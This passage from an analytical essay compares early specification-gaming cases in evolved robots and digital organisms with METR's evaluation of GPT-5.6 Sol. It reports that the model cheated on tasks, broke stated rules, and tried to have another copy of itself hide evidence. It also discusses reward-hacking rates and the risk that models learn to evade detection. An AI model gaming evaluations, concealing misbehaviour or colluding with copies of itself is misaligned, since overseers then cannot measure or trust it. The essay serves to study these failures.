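| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for finding hidden answers. Discarding the runs with cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

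METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR writes that this did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Krčah's somersaulting poles evolved because his program selected for the height they reached, whereas METR only tested GPT-5.6 Sol and did not train it on the results. Whatever led the model to look for exploits must have come from its earlier training, its instructions or both. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a comparison that points towards training. On a test of reward hacking with tools, the language model DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6 per cent of cases, while R1-Zero, a version of it trained further by reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9 per cent. The review calls this suggestive evidence from a single model family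 and does not conclude that larger models cheat more.

### Knowing what the designer wanted

Evolution has no representation of the experimenter's wishes. Mondada and Floreano wanted a robot that navigated, but evolution selected only for V(1 − i). A language model, by contrast, receives its task in ordinary words and has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. It may be able to explain what the designer wants and still do something else. In that case, stating the goal more clearly would not be enough to prevent the exploit.

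There is some evidence for each half of this claim. Models can sometimes recognise the purpose of a test. Dharna and colleagues recount how Anthropic hid one sentence about pizza toppings in a large collection of documents about programming and work, then asked Claude 3 Opus about the toppings. The model found the sentence and added that someone might have inserted it as a joke or to test whether it was paying attention, but it did not exploit anything.

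GPT-5.6 Sol used some strategies that its tasks disallowed, whereas the circling Khepera broke no rule, because nobody had given it any. Some researchers now define reward hacking by whether an agent breaks such rules. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) gave some of its agents a written policy that forbade them to change or delete tests. Its definition counts a forbidden act as reward hacking even if the final answer is correct. The circling robot would not qualify under this definition, although its behaviour was useless.

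METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour. Incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence. Concealment can arise without the model representing anyone's objection, so these incidents do not prove that it did so.

The digital organisms that stopped replicating during tests are a good example. Charles Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication, so his system tested each mutant in isolation and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and organisms evolved that did not replicate when they received them. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them passed. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each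 line of descent and removing organisms as soon as they exceeded their ancestors' rate. The organisms had no information about Ofria or his aims. They seemed to be hiding something because the test had removed those that replicated quickly while it was running.

The case for GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger because the model had written instructions and METR could read the reasoning it wrote while working. METR reports that the model was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. But written reasoning is not a complete record of how a model decides, and Dharna and colleagues regard its reliability as an open question. A more direct test, which METR does not report, would ask a model during the task whether the designer would accept a strategy, then check whether the model used it. METR's results are good evidence that a current model breaks stated rules, but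 weaker evidence that it represents what the designer wanted when it does so.

### Early instances or ordinary bugs

Dharna and colleagues argue that the old robot cases and those in later AI systems show the same problem. The group includes Lehman, Clune and Krakovna, who assembled the earlier collections. The group claims that models trained on human knowledge can make the problem worse by finding more sophisticated exploits, and rejects the idea that exploits were a symptom of "brittle" systems without common sense.

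Part of their case is that different optimisers arrive at similar behaviour. Batra and colleagues removed the rule that ended a trial when a simulated humanoid's body dropped too low. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, so its feet hardly touched the ground. Cully's six-legged robot had similarly avoided using its feet. The two methods are not entirely independent, though, since Batra's reinforcement learning borrowed ideas from novelty search.

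The problem also occurs on expensive machinery. Researchers used reinforcement learning to control the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor in Switzerland. The controller kept the plasma stable, but partly by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put the machine under mechanical strain. The physicists asked the team not to use that controller again, so the team removed its access to the coils and retrained it. This follows one of Skalse and colleagues' general recommendations, to limit the set of possible policies when the reward cannot cover everything. Mondada and Floreano had faced a smaller version of the reactor's problem, because their score did not include wear on the Khepera's gripper.

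The opposing view is that these are ordinary engineering bugs. An extra factor in the fitness function stopped the Kheperas from circling, and a short settling period stopped Sims's creatures from scoring by falling. Many later exploits were just as easy to fix. A program learning to play Pokémon was rewarded for reaching new screens, and it stayed in the first town, where the animated water and flowers counted as new, until its designer raised the threshold for novelty. Skalse and colleagues themselves wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice. On this view, we can learn little about capable systems from the robot cases, because they depended on crude formulas, faulty simulators and controllers that could not understand instructions.

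*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that patching exploits one at a time does not address their structural cause. An evaluation can measure only some of the qualities that matter, so optimisation tends to neglect the rest, and each patch shifts the neglect to other qualities. William Punch's search for low-energy arrangements of carbon is an example. His physicist collaborators changed their model to prevent all the atoms from occupying one point, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

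Optimisation doesn't always harm a quality that the fitness function leaves out. The Kheperas made progress along the corridor, although the full formula never measured it. The structural argument implies that loopholes will remain, but an optimiser won't necessarily use them. Skalse and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a stand-in reward led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. That rate is high, but it can't be taken as typical because the researchers built the rewards to study the problem.

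The two sides also disagree about what happens as systems become more capable, and the evidence is mixed. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers rewarded a learner for reaching a character called the Oracle, several levels down, and gave it extra rewards for what a language model rated as progress. It succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts, but without leaving the first level. It ate a monster that caused hallucinations, which made other monsters look like the Oracle, and the reward function counted them as the Oracle. Earlier methods had never found this exploit, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored better.

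In Minecraft, more relevant knowledge seems to have helped a learner avoid an exploit. A learner that had first imitated videos of human players exploited a glitch that made an item appear in its inventory without being crafted, but a version trained specifically on the opening minutes of human games did not. The researchers suggested that this version was more likely to craft tools properly, which led to larger rewards later.

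For the bug-fixing approach to work, someone also has to notice the exploit. Krčah saw within a few seconds of watching that his jumpers were falling. METR is partly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also have detected more serious problems. METR could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. Mondada and Floreano did not have this problem, because they could see whether a Khepera was still driving in circles.
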